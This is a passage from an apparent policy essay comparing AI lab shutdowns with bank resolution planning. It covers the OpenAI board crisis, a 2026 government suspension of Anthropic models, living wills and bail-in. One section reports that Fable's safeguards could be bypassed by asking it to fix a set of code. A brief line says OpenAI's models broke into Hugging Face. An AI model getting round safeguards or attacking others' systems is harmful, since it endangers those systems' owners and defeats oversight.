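OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and intended the company to carry on without him. This was a much smaller decision than a shutdown, but the directors could not make it last a week, even though they had clear legal authority over a leading lab.

A non-profit controlled OpenAI, and the non-profit's directors had a duty to its mission of benefiting humanity, not to investors. At about noon in California on Friday 17 November, they dismissed Altman on a video call. They also removed the company's president, Greg Brockman, from the board. In a short public statement, they said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, had almost no warning. Brockman resigned that evening.

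On Saturday OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in communication, not from wrongdoing or anything in the company's financial, safety or security practices. This told employees very little about why it had happened. Many also had a lot of money at stake, because investors were about to buy shares from staff at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt.

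Talks about bringing Altman back failed on Sunday, and the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of Twitch, as interim chief executive. Late that night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new research team. By the end of Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. The letter said that Microsoft had promised them all jobs. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, also signed, although as a director he had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return, with a new board that included only one of the directors who had dismissed him.

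OpenAI gave a fuller explanation in March 2024, when it published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale. The firm found that the board had acted within its powers but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the directors had acted in haste, without a full inquiry or advance notice to the people most affected, and had not expected to destabilise the company. Altman rejoined the board when the summary was published. OpenAI released only the summary, so outsiders cannot check the findings.

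Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said on a podcast in May 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and misinformed it about the company's safety processes. She said the directors kept their plan secret because they expected him to do everything he could to undermine them once he found out. Like Lehman's executives, they had a sensible reason to avoid a leak, but secrecy left them without allies or a prepared case when the news broke.

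Sutskever testified in October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. At the independent directors' request, he had written a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct, so the board did have material to support its decision. He called the process rushed, blamed the board's inexperience, and said he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. He also confirmed that the board had discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend.

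According to Sutskever, executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. Her remark may be one reason some commentators describe the episode as a failed attempt to shut the company down, but accepting that a company might collapse is different from ordering it to close. Shear, who had asked about the board's reasons before taking the job, also said the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

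A board that wanted to close OpenAI that weekend would have faced the same obstacles. Nadella said publicly that Microsoft had the rights, people and computing power to continue if OpenAI disappeared. Closing the company might have moved its work to Microsoft, beyond the board's control.

It is harder to tell which preparation would have changed the outcome. A detailed explanation on Friday might have won over some employees, but they would still have had a financial interest in Altman's return, and Microsoft would still have had good reason to hire them. Suspending Altman during an inquiry would have been easier to defend than dismissing him, but he might have used the time to organise against the directors.

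### Anthropic, June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. According to *The Law of Stop*, a law professor's study (Perez, 2026), it was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, but with filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or run important infrastructure.

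The US government's order arrived three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon in Washington. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The deadline was 90 minutes, according to a report by the news site Axios that Perez cites. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

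Anthropic apologised to customers and called the order a misunderstanding in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. The government had not explained its concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned Fable's safeguards could be bypassed, essentially by asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix its flaws. The company argued that other public models could find the same minor flaws, and that the bypass did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the government published no evidence that would let outsiders judge.

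The order was not aimed at American customers, but they lost access, and so did the organisations using Mythos 5 to find weaknesses in their own systems. Customers could still use Anthropic's other models, though these were not equal replacements. The company then trained a new filter to block the method officials had seen. The government loosened its restrictions on Mythos on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

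Anthropic turned off its two best models at very short notice and later turned them back on. However, it had no way to turn them off for only some users. Blocking users by country is fairly easy but would not have satisfied the order, which also covered foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic would have needed proof of nationality from every user, which is a lot to collect in case a government someday requires it. A lab cannot prepare for every kind of partial stop, and this one would have been hard to foresee.

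The process could have been better on both sides. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted it to follow a procedure set out in law and based on technical facts. An agreed procedure could also have specified what evidence would end the suspension. Perez notes that the models returned in stages, based on evidence, and that existing legal provisions for stopping AI systems almost entirely neglect how to return them to service.

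A lab can make a partial stop easier by limiting a model's release from the start. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6 two weeks after the order against Anthropic. At the government's request, it gave the model to a small group of partners first, and the administration cleared a wider launch in July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI complained about the delay, but it did not have to withdraw the model from millions of people who already relied on it.

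### How the failures compare

Lehman and Anthropic both stopped more than they needed to because they could not stop one part alone. Lehman's parent company could not fail without causing the failure of subsidiaries that depended on its cash and guarantees, including some that were still solvent. Anthropic could not exclude one group of users without excluding all of them. A lab that wanted to halt frontier training but keep serving customers could have the same problem if both activities used the same staff, computing contracts and software.

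The people affected also got a poor explanation in each case, but this did more harm in some cases than in others. Lehman's trading partners would have left even after an excellent explanation, because they had a financial reason to leave. OpenAI's employees were deciding whom to trust, and the directors gave them little reason to trust the board. Anthropic's customers had no say in the withdrawal, so a better explanation would mainly have helped them plan. A lab should therefore prepare its explanation to staff most carefully, because it needs their cooperation and can't force them to give it.

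The freedom to leave did more damage than poor communication. US law let Lehman's trading partners end their contracts when they most wanted to, and Microsoft's offer let OpenAI's employees threaten to leave without risking unemployment. Anthropic's customers could also switch to rival models, though it is unclear how many did, and a withdrawal of less than three weeks is weak evidence of what would happen in a permanent one.

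Rivals were ready to take over in all three cases. Barclays helped to limit the damage from Lehman's collapse by taking on the bank's brokerage staff and customer accounts. But when a lab closes because its work is dangerous, the aim is to end that work, so a rival that hired the whole research team would defeat the purpose. Plans copied from banking could therefore make a lab's closure cheaper but less effective.

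Lehman's bankruptcy also did some lasting harm to outsiders, even when rivals were ready to take its place. Denison, Fleming and Sarkar (2019) suggest in *Customer and Employee Losses in Lehman's Bankruptcy* that the most notable losses of this kind fell on mutual funds that relied on the bank's specialised advice and companies that issued shares through it. Businesses that have built their products around one lab's model might suffer similarly if that lab shut down.

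These three cases were chosen because they went badly, so they cannot show how often improvised stops fail. They also differ too much for us to isolate a cause. Lehman had run out of lenders in the middle of a financial panic, and would have lost a great deal of money even with a perfect plan. OpenAI's directors were trying to change the company's leadership, and the government forced Anthropic to act. We cannot learn from these cases how a thriving lab would behave if its own managers decided to stop.

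Perez studied a much larger set of incidents in which AI systems did harm. Two language models from different companies classified about 1,400 of them, and Perez kept 1,213 for analysis. In roughly 80% of those, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was usually legal or institutional authority if the harm was informational, economic or social, and technical capacity if the harm was physical or the system acted on its own. This supports the idea that stops fail for different reasons in different settings. But a collection of harmful incidents leaves out stops that came early enough to prevent harm, so it also cannot show how often improvised stops work.

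Improvising sometimes works. In September 1998, when the large hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was close to collapse, the New York Fed brought together 14 banks and securities firms. They worked out rescue terms in two days and eventually committed $3.6 billion, enough to avoid a disorderly liquidation. The fund had few main creditors, and each stood to lose heavily if they failed to agree. Officials deliberately followed the same model with Lehman ten years later. The banks again agreed to pay, but the plan failed over a guarantee that the New York Fed's chief lawyer had not expected to be the difficult part.

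Hugging Face, the AI company that OpenAI's models broke into in July 2026, also stopped the attack without knowing where it came from. OpenAI didn't trace the attack to its own models until four days later. Hugging Face could act quickly because it controlled the systems under attack and had strong reasons to protect them. A lab's managers would also control their own systems, but shutting them down would go against the company's immediate interests.

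## How banks are prepared for closure before they fail

Years before Lehman failed, while the bank was healthy, its managers could have found the weaknesses that made its bankruptcy so destructive. Since 2008, governments have made the largest banks look for such weaknesses in advance and fix them.

The international standard for this work is *Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes for Financial Institutions* (2014). The Financial Stability Board (FSB), a body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the major economies, adopted the standard in 2011 and added guidance in 2014. Countries put it into effect through their own laws. In the United States, section 165(d) of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires living wills from the largest banking groups, and Title II lets the FDIC take over a failing group whose bankruptcy would endanger the financial system. The European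 Union's Bank Recovery and Resolution Directive of 2014 and Britain's Banking Act 2009 give public authorities similar powers.

Under the FSB standard, the public authority writes the resolution plan, using information from the bank's managers. American banks write their own plans, which must show how they could reorganise or close under ordinary bankruptcy law, within a reasonable time and without serious harm to the country's financial stability. To use the fallback, Title II, on a bank's parent company, the Treasury Secretary must consult the President and have a recommendation from two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's.

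### What has to keep running

A living will separates the parts of a bank that the public needs from the parts that mainly matter to its owners. The US rule, *Resolution Plans* (eCFR, 2019), defines an operation as critical if its failure or interruption would threaten US financial stability, and a business line as "core" if its failure would cost the bank a great deal of revenue, profit or market value. For example, a very profitable trading desk can be easier for the economy to do without than a routine business that processes other banks' payments, which may be critical.

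Each bank draws up its own list of critical operations. Regulators review the lists at least every six years and can add to them. To drop an operation that regulators had not also listed, a bank must explain in writing why it originally considered the operation critical and why it no longer does.

The bank then traces what each operation depends on. The Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Resolution Plans Required*, the original version of the rule, required banks to map their critical operations and core business lines to the legal entities and information systems behind them. At Lehman, such a map would have shown that foreign subsidiaries relied on the US brokerage's staff and computers. The FSB also wants contracts for shared services to survive a bank's failure and be transferable to a buyer. Banks should be able to produce the essential information quickly, for example within 24 hours.

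A map does not fix the problems it shows, so the standard lets authorities order changes while the bank is still open. They can require the bank to simplify its structure or change its business practices, and they should consider whether to move critical functions into a separate company that is protected from problems elsewhere in the group.

### Putting the money in place

When a bank looks weak, depositors and overnight lenders can withdraw their money before the losses reach them. Regulators therefore make the largest banks issue long-term bonds to absorb those losses. Bondholders rank behind depositors and cannot demand early repayment. Under an international standard that took full effect in 2022, the largest banks must generally have shares and such debt worth at least 18% of their risk-weighted assets. Investors know the risk when they buy the bonds and can demand higher interest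 in return.

A bank also needs cash in the company that has to make a payment, on the day it is due. Lehman's London brokerage had none when its parent failed. Regulators could make every subsidiary hold its own reserve, but this is expensive. If each of three subsidiaries might need 10, but only one of them at a time, the parent can cover them all with 10, whereas separate reserves would take 30. However, a bankruptcy court or the parent's other creditors might stop the money from reaching the subsidiary that needs it. Large American banks therefore keep some money in the subsidiaries and some centrally, and the parent signs agreements in advance, secured on its assets, to pass money down before it fails.

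Moore & Van Allen's *A Lighter Supervisory Touch but Not a Lower Bar* (2026), a law firm's account of the latest reviews, describes exercises in which banks practised raising cash in case these sums proved too small, by speeding up asset sales, delaying less important payments and drawing on backup funding. The FSB also allows temporary public funding, provided the authorities recover any loss from shareholders and unsecured creditors or, if necessary, from the financial industry.

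### Acting before the money runs out

An orderly closure costs money, so a bank has to begin while it still has some. Under the FSB standard, authorities should step in before a bank's debts exceed its assets and before shareholders have lost everything, using clear indicators that the bank is no longer viable.

American banks write governance playbooks that set out who must meet and what they must decide as the bank's capital and liquid funds fall to specified levels. Suppose a bank has $60 billion in liquid funds and estimates that its subsidiaries would need $35 billion to get through the parent's bankruptcy. Its playbook might require the board to meet and hire bankruptcy lawyers when funds fall to $50 billion. (Lehman hired its bankruptcy lawyers only five days before it filed.) As funds approach $35 billion, the parent would pass its money down to the subsidiaries and file for bankruptcy.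 If the directors wait until only $20 billion is left, the subsidiaries will have too little and the plan will fail, even if the rest of it is sound.

Triggers of this kind usually require directors to meet and decide what to do. Directors may hesitate because shareholders could sue them for giving up too soon. Under the FSB standard, the law should protect directors who carry out an authority's decisions and authority staff who act in good faith. A court should be able to award compensation afterwards but not reverse the closure.

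### Closing only the parent

In a "single point of entry" closure, only the parent company fails. The parent of a large banking group mainly owns subsidiaries, which take deposits, make payments and trade. If a subsidiary loses money, the parent cancels loans it has made to that subsidiary or puts in more capital, so the loss falls on the parent's shareholders and bondholders.

Under Title II, the FDIC would move the subsidiaries to a temporary "bridge" company and leave the old shares and debts behind. Creditors would later receive shares in the successor. Customers would keep dealing with the same subsidiary. Some international groups, including HSBC, plan instead for several regional parents to go through resolution separately.

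The method depends on preventing the subsidiaries' trading partners from ending their contracts because the parent has failed, as happened at Lehman. Under the FSB standard, resolution should not count as a default while the bank keeps meeting its obligations. If partners still have a right to terminate, the authority should be able to suspend it briefly, for example for up to two business days. Over a weekend, that may be long enough to move the contracts to a solvent company. Partners can still end their contracts if the bank misses a payment.

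National laws don't fully solve this problem. An American law may not bind a contract governed by English law, and American bankruptcy law still exempts most derivatives from its usual freeze. So in 2017, US regulators adopted rules requiring the largest banks to write the limits into the contracts themselves.

### A bail-in with numbers

In a simplified example, a bank has assets of 100, funded by 80 of deposits, 15 of loss-absorbing debt and 5 of shareholders' equity. Borrowers default, and the assets fall to 90.

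| | Before the loss | After the loss | After the bail-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Deposits | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Loss-absorbing debt | 15 | 15 | 4 |
| Shareholders' equity | 5 | −5 | 6 |

After the loss, the bank owes 95 and has 90. The authority cancels the old shares, which absorbs 5 of the loss, and writes the debt down from 15 to 10, which absorbs the other 5. The bank can now cover its debts, but with no equity, one more bad loan would make it insolvent again. So the authority converts 6 of the remaining debt into new shares and leaves 4 as debt.

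The bank reopens with equity of 6 against assets of 90, or 6.7%, compared with 5% before the loss. The old shareholders have lost everything. The bondholders had claims of 15 and now hold 4 of debt and 6 of shares, so they have lost a third of their money and now own the bank. Depositors have lost nothing. If the bank had taken 95 of deposits instead of issuing this debt, depositors or taxpayers would have had to cover the shortfall of 5.

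The FSB standard gives the bondholders some protection by entitling creditors to compensation if they receive less than they would have in an ordinary liquidation. If a hurried sale of the assets would have raised 84, the bondholders would have received 4 after depositors had taken their 80, which is less than the 10 they receive in the bail-in. But if a court later found that a liquidation would have raised 92, the bondholders' share would have been 12, and they would be entitled to 2 in compensation.

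In a bail-in, the shares and debt can absorb losses of at most 20. Cancelling debt also brings in no cash, so if depositors want to withdraw 15 on Monday and the bank has 8 in cash, the bank needs a loan even though it is solvent. The new shares may also be worth less than the accounts suggest, because investors will wonder whether the assets are worth 90.

### How regulators judge a plan

Some of the first American living wills ran to tens of thousands of pages, but regulators judged that all 11 of the largest firms had fallen short of the minimum requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Living Wills*.

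Regulators class the faults they find in a plan as deficiencies or shortcomings. A deficiency could make the plan unworkable, so the bank must correct it and resubmit the plan. A shortcoming raises doubts about the plan but is less serious, and the bank can usually address it in its next submission. If a bank doesn't correct a deficiency, regulators can impose stricter capital, leverage or liquidity requirements, or limit its growth and activities, under the eCFR's *Failure to cure deficiencies on resubmission of a resolution plan*. If the problem persists for another two years, they can make the bank sell businesses.

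In April 2016 the Federal Reserve and the FDIC announced their findings on the 2015 resolution plans of the eight largest US banks. They had examined capital, liquidity, governance, operations, legal entity structure, derivatives, and how well each bank had responded to earlier criticism, according to FindKnowDo's *Federal Reserve and FDIC Explain Recent Resolution Planning Determinations*. They jointly found five plans not credible, those of Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo. American Banker's *Megabanks Bomb Living Will Tests* reported that their objections included doubts about liquidity and problems with governance triggers and with services shared between companies in the same group.

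Only the FDIC found Goldman Sachs's plan not credible, and only the Federal Reserve found Morgan Stanley's not credible. A bank has to correct a deficiency only if both agencies identify it (Lambert 2016, Reuters). So although seven of the eight plans were rejected by at least one regulator, only five banks had to correct deficiencies by 1 October or risk penalties. The eighth plan, Citigroup's, passed with shortcomings. Requiring agreement protects banks from one overzealous regulator, but it also lets a bank leave deficiencies uncorrected when the regulators disagree.

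The agencies acted on the threat of penalties in December 2016, when they decided that Wells Fargo had not corrected two of its deficiencies and barred it from setting up international banking entities or acquiring non-bank subsidiaries. They lifted the restrictions the following April, after the bank submitted an adequate revision.

The 2026 results were very different from the 2016 verdicts. In May, the Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters* (2026) reported no deficiencies or shortcomings in the plans of the eight largest US banks or 56 foreign ones. The agencies also decided that four of the American banks had fixed weaknesses from 2023 in their plans for derivatives. In September they questioned whether American Express's plan was feasible, but found no formal deficiencies in it or in the plans of 14 other large banks (Sanneh (2026), in *Fed & FDIC cite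 'significant uncertainty' in Amex living will*).

The banks' plans have probably improved after more than a decade of practice, but the reviewers have changed too. Moore & Van Allen note that in every earlier round at least some of the eight largest banks had received a shortcoming, and partly link the milder tone to the Trump administration's deregulation and a shortage of staff at the agencies. When the agencies accepted the derivatives fixes, they cited checks by the banks' own risk managers and auditors. The clean results are therefore weaker evidence of readiness than they would have been under the 2016 reviewers. The agencies expect to test the banks' capabilities further when the next full plans arrive in 2027.

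### Commitment or paperwork

*Living Wills and Pre-Commitment* (Feibelman 2011) treats living wills as a form of pre-commitment. The idea makes most sense if the people binding themselves are the government officials who decide whether to rescue a bank. Suppose a rescue would cost the government 50, made up of 40 for the rescue itself and 10 for breaking its word. A disorderly failure would cost 90, so the government rescues the bank. If planning reduces the cost of failure to 45, letting the bank fail becomes the better choice.

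Under the Dodd-Frank Act, neither a bankruptcy court nor the FDIC has to follow a living will, and nobody can sue on the basis of one. A living will affects the later choice mainly through what the bank changes while preparing it, such as its contracts, its legal structure and where it keeps its money. Other rules make a rescue harder. In the European Union, shareholders and creditors must generally bear losses equal to at least 8% of a bank's liabilities and capital before the industry's resolution fund can help cover the rest. For the bank in the example, that would be 8 out of 100.

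The best-known critic now in office is Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks and sits on the FDIC's board. In a speech in January 2026, he called the plans "compliance exercises" and said that failed banks often had not followed them, according to FindKnowDo's *OCC Comptroller Criticizes FDIC's Bank Resolution Plans*. In May he abstained from the FDIC's vote on the feedback letters. Gould (2026) complained that regulators first asked for plans, then also for capabilities, and then for assurance that the capabilities worked. He wrote that the failure of one of the largest banks would "almost certainly not" follow its plan. He has suggested that a new plan every five to ten years would be enough.

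His prediction is probably right, but it mainly weakens the case for detailed scenarios. Bonds that can absorb losses are useful whatever causes the losses, and a contract that survives the parent's failure does so whenever the failure happens. Gould also complains that regulators imposed the capital and liquidity requirements through guidance and letters without inviting public comment. The requirements could be useful even if he is right about how they were made. Bautzer (2026), in *Why watering down resolution plans is a bad idea*, defended the plans by arguing that banking crises can be avoided even though some banks will inevitably fail.

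The FDIC's chairman, Travis Hill, wants shorter plans and better data. In June the agency proposed rewriting a separate rule, which covers insured banks rather than the groups that own them. The FDIC had expanded this rule after several banks failed in 2023, according to Freshfields' *FDIC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Bank Resolution Planning Requirements* (2026). Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions* reports that the proposal would drop more than half of the required content and focus on the operational information the FDIC would need in a failure. The rule would cover 32 banks instead of 48, and the FDIC would no longer judge whether a plan is credible, according to KPMG's *Resolution Submissions* (2026).

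The FDIC's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Assessments Thresholds, Rate Schedules, and Adjustments* (2026) describes a companion proposal to charge large banks up to one basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) less for deposit insurance if they prepare for possible failure. To qualify, they would give the FDIC access to specified data and help it test the online "data rooms" where potential buyers would examine a failed bank. A bank whose premium is calculated on a base of $100 billion would save up to $10 million a year.

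The FDIC can use a bank's records to close it in a way nobody planned. But a regulator that stops judging whether plans are credible loses some of its power to make a healthy bank change. A lab would need up-to-date records of its contracts, its computing and every copy of its model weights, as well as someone outside the lab who could reject its preparations.

### What a lab could copy

Most of the tools for banks have a rough counterpart at a lab. The shutdown plan in the table sets out in advance how the lab would pause or wind down, who would decide, and how the lab would pay for it. The stop authority is the person or body with the power to order the stop.

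| Bank tool | Failure it answers | Counterpart at a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Living will | Managers improvise during the crisis | A shutdown plan that the lab updates as it grows |
| Map of critical operations and shared services | Closing one part brings down others | A list of services to keep and work to stop, with the staff, chips and software that each uses |
| Loss-absorbing debt and bail-in | Depositors or taxpayers pay | Terms that tell investors in advance that they will bear the cost of a stop |
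| Liquidity in each subsidiary | Cash is in the wrong place | A cash reserve that the lab cannot spend on training |
| Playbook and early triggers | The board acts too late | Triggers tied to research findings, and a named stop authority |
| Single point of entry | The whole group fails together | Frontier training set up so that it can close while other services continue |
| Contractual stays | Trading partners leave at once | Contracts that give customers, staff and suppliers reasons to stay through a stop |
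| Review, resubmission and penalties | The plan exists only on paper | An outside examiner who can reject the plan and make the lab pay for its faults |

The analogy is weakest where the two kinds of closure have opposite aims. Resolution keeps a bank's vital services running, but a bridge company or buyer that continued a lab's hazardous work would defeat the purpose of the shutdown. A lab therefore has to apply the banking tools selectively. Contracts that transfer easily to a buyer are useful for customer support or for an existing model that hospitals rely on, but similar contracts for a cluster of chips reserved for frontier training could help a rival train frontier models faster.

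Single point of entry also fits a lab poorly, because the lab would be closing a central part of its business. A bank's parent does little business of its own, so it can fail without customers noticing. Frontier training is the part of a lab that investors are counting on most, and it shares researchers and computing with everything else. Even if the lab could separate it neatly, the rest of the lab would lose much of its value when it closed.

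A lab's investors would also have more reason to resist a shutdown than a bank's. In the bail-in example, the bank had lost 10 before the authority stepped in, and the bondholders did better than they would have in a hurried liquidation. If a profitable lab worth 100 stops and is then worth 20, the decision to stop has cost its owners 80. No safeguard could guarantee that they would be as well off as if the lab had carried on. Terms agreed in advance can settle who bears the loss, but the owners would still gain by preventing the shutdown.

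A bank's owners cannot prevent a closure, because the authority can override them, replace the managers and transfer the business without anyone's consent. A lab that shuts itself down has only its contracts and its own governance rules to rely on. It could ask suppliers to accept a delay but could not impose one, and no contract can keep researchers who want to leave. The two-day stay also suits a closure that takes a weekend. A lab might need months to wind down its contracts and secure its models, and rivals could be hiring its researchers throughout.

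The lab would also have to recognise when to shut down. A bank's accounts can be misleading, but everyone agrees that a bank has failed if it cannot pay its debts. Researchers have no comparable test for whether a model is too dangerous to build.

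## Whether prepared bank closures held up in practice

Governments introduced living wills and bail-in partly to convince lenders that the next large bank to fail would not be rescued. Interest rates provide some evidence of whether lenders believed this, because lenders who expect a rescue will lend to a risky bank at low rates. Several banks have also failed under the new rules, so we can compare what the authorities had prepared with what they did.

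### What lenders came to expect

A large bank pays more interest than a very safe borrower. The difference, called its credit spread, depends roughly on the chance that the bank becomes insolvent, the chance that nobody then rescues it, and the share of their money that lenders would lose. Suppose a bank has a 1% chance of insolvency in a year, and its lenders would lose half their money without a rescue. If they think a rescue is 95% likely, they need about 2.5 basis points a year to cover their expected loss. If they think it is 87% likely, they need 6.5. But the spread would also reach 6.5 if they still thought a rescue was 95% likely and the chance of insolvency rose to 2.6%, so anyone who studies spreads has to separate these two causes.

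*The Decline of Too Big to Fail* (Berndt, Duffie and Zhu, 2025) fits a model of a bank's value to the accounts of six of the largest US banks and to the market prices of their debt, shares and share options. Share and option prices indicate how close investors think a bank is to insolvency, and debt prices indicate how much its lenders expect to lose if it becomes insolvent. At the same risk of insolvency, the banks' wholesale borrowing (from professional lenders, not depositors) cost about 170% more after the 2008 crisis than before it.

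The American Economic Association's *Still too big to fail?* (2025) gives the probabilities behind this result. Before the crisis, market prices implied about a 5% chance that one of these banks would get no bailout if it approached insolvency. That chance later rose to around 10%, and eventually to as much as 20%. In the model, the chance of a bailout still averages about 87%. Borrowing costs can rise steeply even when lenders think a rescue is very likely, as in the example above, where the spread rises by 160%.

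These levels depend heavily on the model. An earlier version of the work, which Duffie described in EDHEC's *Still Too Big to Fail?*, put the chance of a bailout at 65% before the crisis and about 20% after it. Both versions find a large fall, so we can be fairly confident that the chance fell, but neither reliably estimates how likely a rescue is. Comparing the periods before and after the crisis also can't show which change persuaded lenders that a bailout was less likely. Lehman's creditors lost most of their money, bailouts became very unpopular, and Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, all within two years.

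In *Bailout Expectations, Default Risk and the Dynamics of Bank Credit Spreads*, Falasconi (2025) tried to divide the rise in spreads among its causes by estimating the chance of default from share options and comparing it with the price of credit default swaps, which insure a lender against a borrower's default. Before the crisis, prices implied that lenders would lose about 10% of their money if a large US bank defaulted. The implied loss was near 30% for much of the 2010s and still around 20% in 2020, although the chance of default had returned to its earlier level.

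The average spread of large US banks rose by 34 basis points. Falasconi attributes 28 of these to lower expectations of a bailout and 18 to weaker finances, while tighter capital rules lowered the spread by about 12. This split relies on his model's assumption that banks borrow less, and so default less often, once lenders stop counting on a rescue. If banks became safer for a reason the model leaves out, the split would change.

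### The effect of living wills

Cetorelli and Traina (2018), in *Resolving “Too Big to Fail”*, studied living wills using a sample of 159 US banks from 2009 to 2016, 23 of which had to write one. The largest filed in July 2012 and the rest by December 2013. Cetorelli and Traina compared each of the 23 with a weighted mixture of banks that filed no plan, choosing the weights so that the mixture's funding costs before the rule matched the bank's as closely as possible. They then measured how far the two banks' funding costs diverged after the rule.

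The banks with living wills paid about 22 basis points more for their capital, which includes shares, debt and deposits. This increase was roughly a tenth of their funding costs, or $42 billion a year for all 23 banks combined. The return that shareholders required rose by about 80 basis points, while the cost of deposits did not change measurably. The deposit result supports the finding, because deposit insurance already protected most depositors and a living will should make little difference to them.

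But JPMorgan had no close match among the banks without living wills. The 23 banks with living wills had an average market value of about $41 billion, against $9 billion for their artificial counterparts. The largest banks also faced new capital rules, liquidity rules and stress tests in the same years, so the estimate may include some of their effects. Cetorelli and Traina argue that 22 basis points is a lower bound, since planning should also have made the banks safer and therefore cheaper to fund.

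The estimates for single banks are harder to explain. Citigroup's cost rose by 76 basis points, which fits the theory. But the largest rise, 88 points, was at Discover Financial, a credit card company with $69 billion of assets that few would have called too big to fail. Costs rose by just 1 point at Bank of New York Mellon and 3 at State Street, which hold and transfer securities for much of the financial system. On average, the effect was stronger at banks whose failure would have done more damage. But the estimates vary so much between banks that I have only moderate confidence in the finding that living wills raised costs by 22 points.

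Other evidence suggests that large banks lost some of their advantage. Acharya and Anginer report that before the Dodd-Frank Act, the spreads of large financial firms responded less to risk than those of small ones, and that this difference was gone after 2012. Cetorelli and Traina cite an earlier study by Acharya and others, which found that bond spreads did not move around the time the Act passed, but lenders may have been waiting to see whether anyone would enforce it.

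### Actual losses and new laws

Lenders to European banks seem to have learned more from watching other lenders lose money than from legislation. In *Bail-in expectations for European banks*, Schäfer, Schnabel and Weder di Mauro (2016) measured how the prices of 64 banks' credit default swaps and 85 banks' shares moved around five bail-ins between 2011 and 2014, and around the main steps towards a new EU law. They dated the events by reading the front pages of about 1,200 issues of the Financial Times.

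The biggest market reaction came in March 2013, when Cyprus and the euro area's finance ministers made lenders and large depositors bear the losses of failing Cypriot banks. The cost of insuring other European banks' debt rose by 12 basis points after Cyprus proposed a levy on all deposits, and by 15 after the final deal a week later. For banks in Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain, it rose by 22 and 31. A year later the EU provisionally agreed the Single Resolution Mechanism, which would give a central authority the power to close failing banks in the euro area. That agreement moved the same prices by only about 3 points.

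The comparison probably understates the law's effect. Politicians negotiated the law in public for nearly two years, so lenders had time to adjust before any single announcement, and they may have learned from Cyprus what it would contain. The Cyprus figures may also include fear of runs on weak banks elsewhere, which a proposal to tax even insured deposits could have caused. Schäfer and colleagues think that news about the health of other banks was less important, because those banks' problems were already public.

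Lenders learned little about other banks from some bail-ins. When Denmark closed Amagerbanken in 2011, analysts expected its senior lenders to lose 41% of their money, yet prices at other European banks hardly moved. Amagerbanken was small, and Danish officials would not decide what happened to a bank in Madrid. By the same reasoning, a lab that keeps its promise to stop gives outsiders some reason to believe its next promise, but little reason to believe a different lab with different managers.

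The response to Cyprus was also stronger in countries whose governments had more debt. Lenders apparently believed in bail-in most where the government could not afford a bailout. Schelling's bargainer is similarly credible because he no longer has the alternative. A German promise not to rescue a German bank was harder to believe, since Germany could easily have paid.

FSB (2021), which drew on many such studies, concluded that the reforms had reduced the risks from large banks and made closing them more credible, but noted that its evidence was indirect because few banks had gone through resolution. The draft, *Evaluation of the effects of too-big-to-fail reforms* (2020), reported that large banks' borrowing-cost advantage had shrunk since 2012 but was still at least as big as before the crisis. It cautioned against crediting the reforms with the decline or treating the years before 2007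 as normal, since markets had underestimated risk then.

Some of the draft's other findings fit bail-in more closely. Investors treated the debt of a bank's parent company as riskier than the debt of its subsidiaries, which makes sense if they expect only the parent to fail. Rating agencies in several countries had stopped assuming government support, though they did not rule it out.

The FSB was evaluating standards it had written itself, and its conclusions were disputed. In *Twelve Years after the Financial Crisis* (2021), the economist Martin Hellwig argued that large banks were still too big to fail and that the FSB had taken too narrow a view of what shareholders' equity does. In a later publication, the FSB acknowledged that governments had continued to support failing banks.

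### Banco Popular, June 2017

The sale of Banco Popular is one of the clearest cases of a closure that did go through. Popular was a Spanish bank with about €147 billion of assets, many of them bad property loans. In early June 2017 its depositors were withdrawing money quickly, and on 6 June the European Central Bank declared it failing or likely to fail.

Overnight the Single Resolution Board, the central authority the EU had created, cancelled Popular's shares and wiped out one class of its junior bonds. It converted another class into new shares and sold the bank to Santander, a larger Spanish rival, for €1. Branches opened normally in the morning. Junior bondholders lost about €2 billion, and taxpayers paid nothing. The EU's General Court rejected investors' challenges to the decision in 2022.

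The Board did not follow the plan it had adopted six months earlier, which called for a bail-in that would have left Popular independent. A bail-in brings in no cash, and Popular was running out of it. A sale to Santander solved the problem because depositors trusted Santander. The sale was possible in one night partly because Popular had already been looking for a buyer, so Santander had studied its accounts.

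Popular did mostly ordinary lending and had a strong domestic rival that wanted its customers. Its closure is good evidence that the new legal powers work for a bank like it, but weaker evidence that they would work for a global bank with large trading operations.

### Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023

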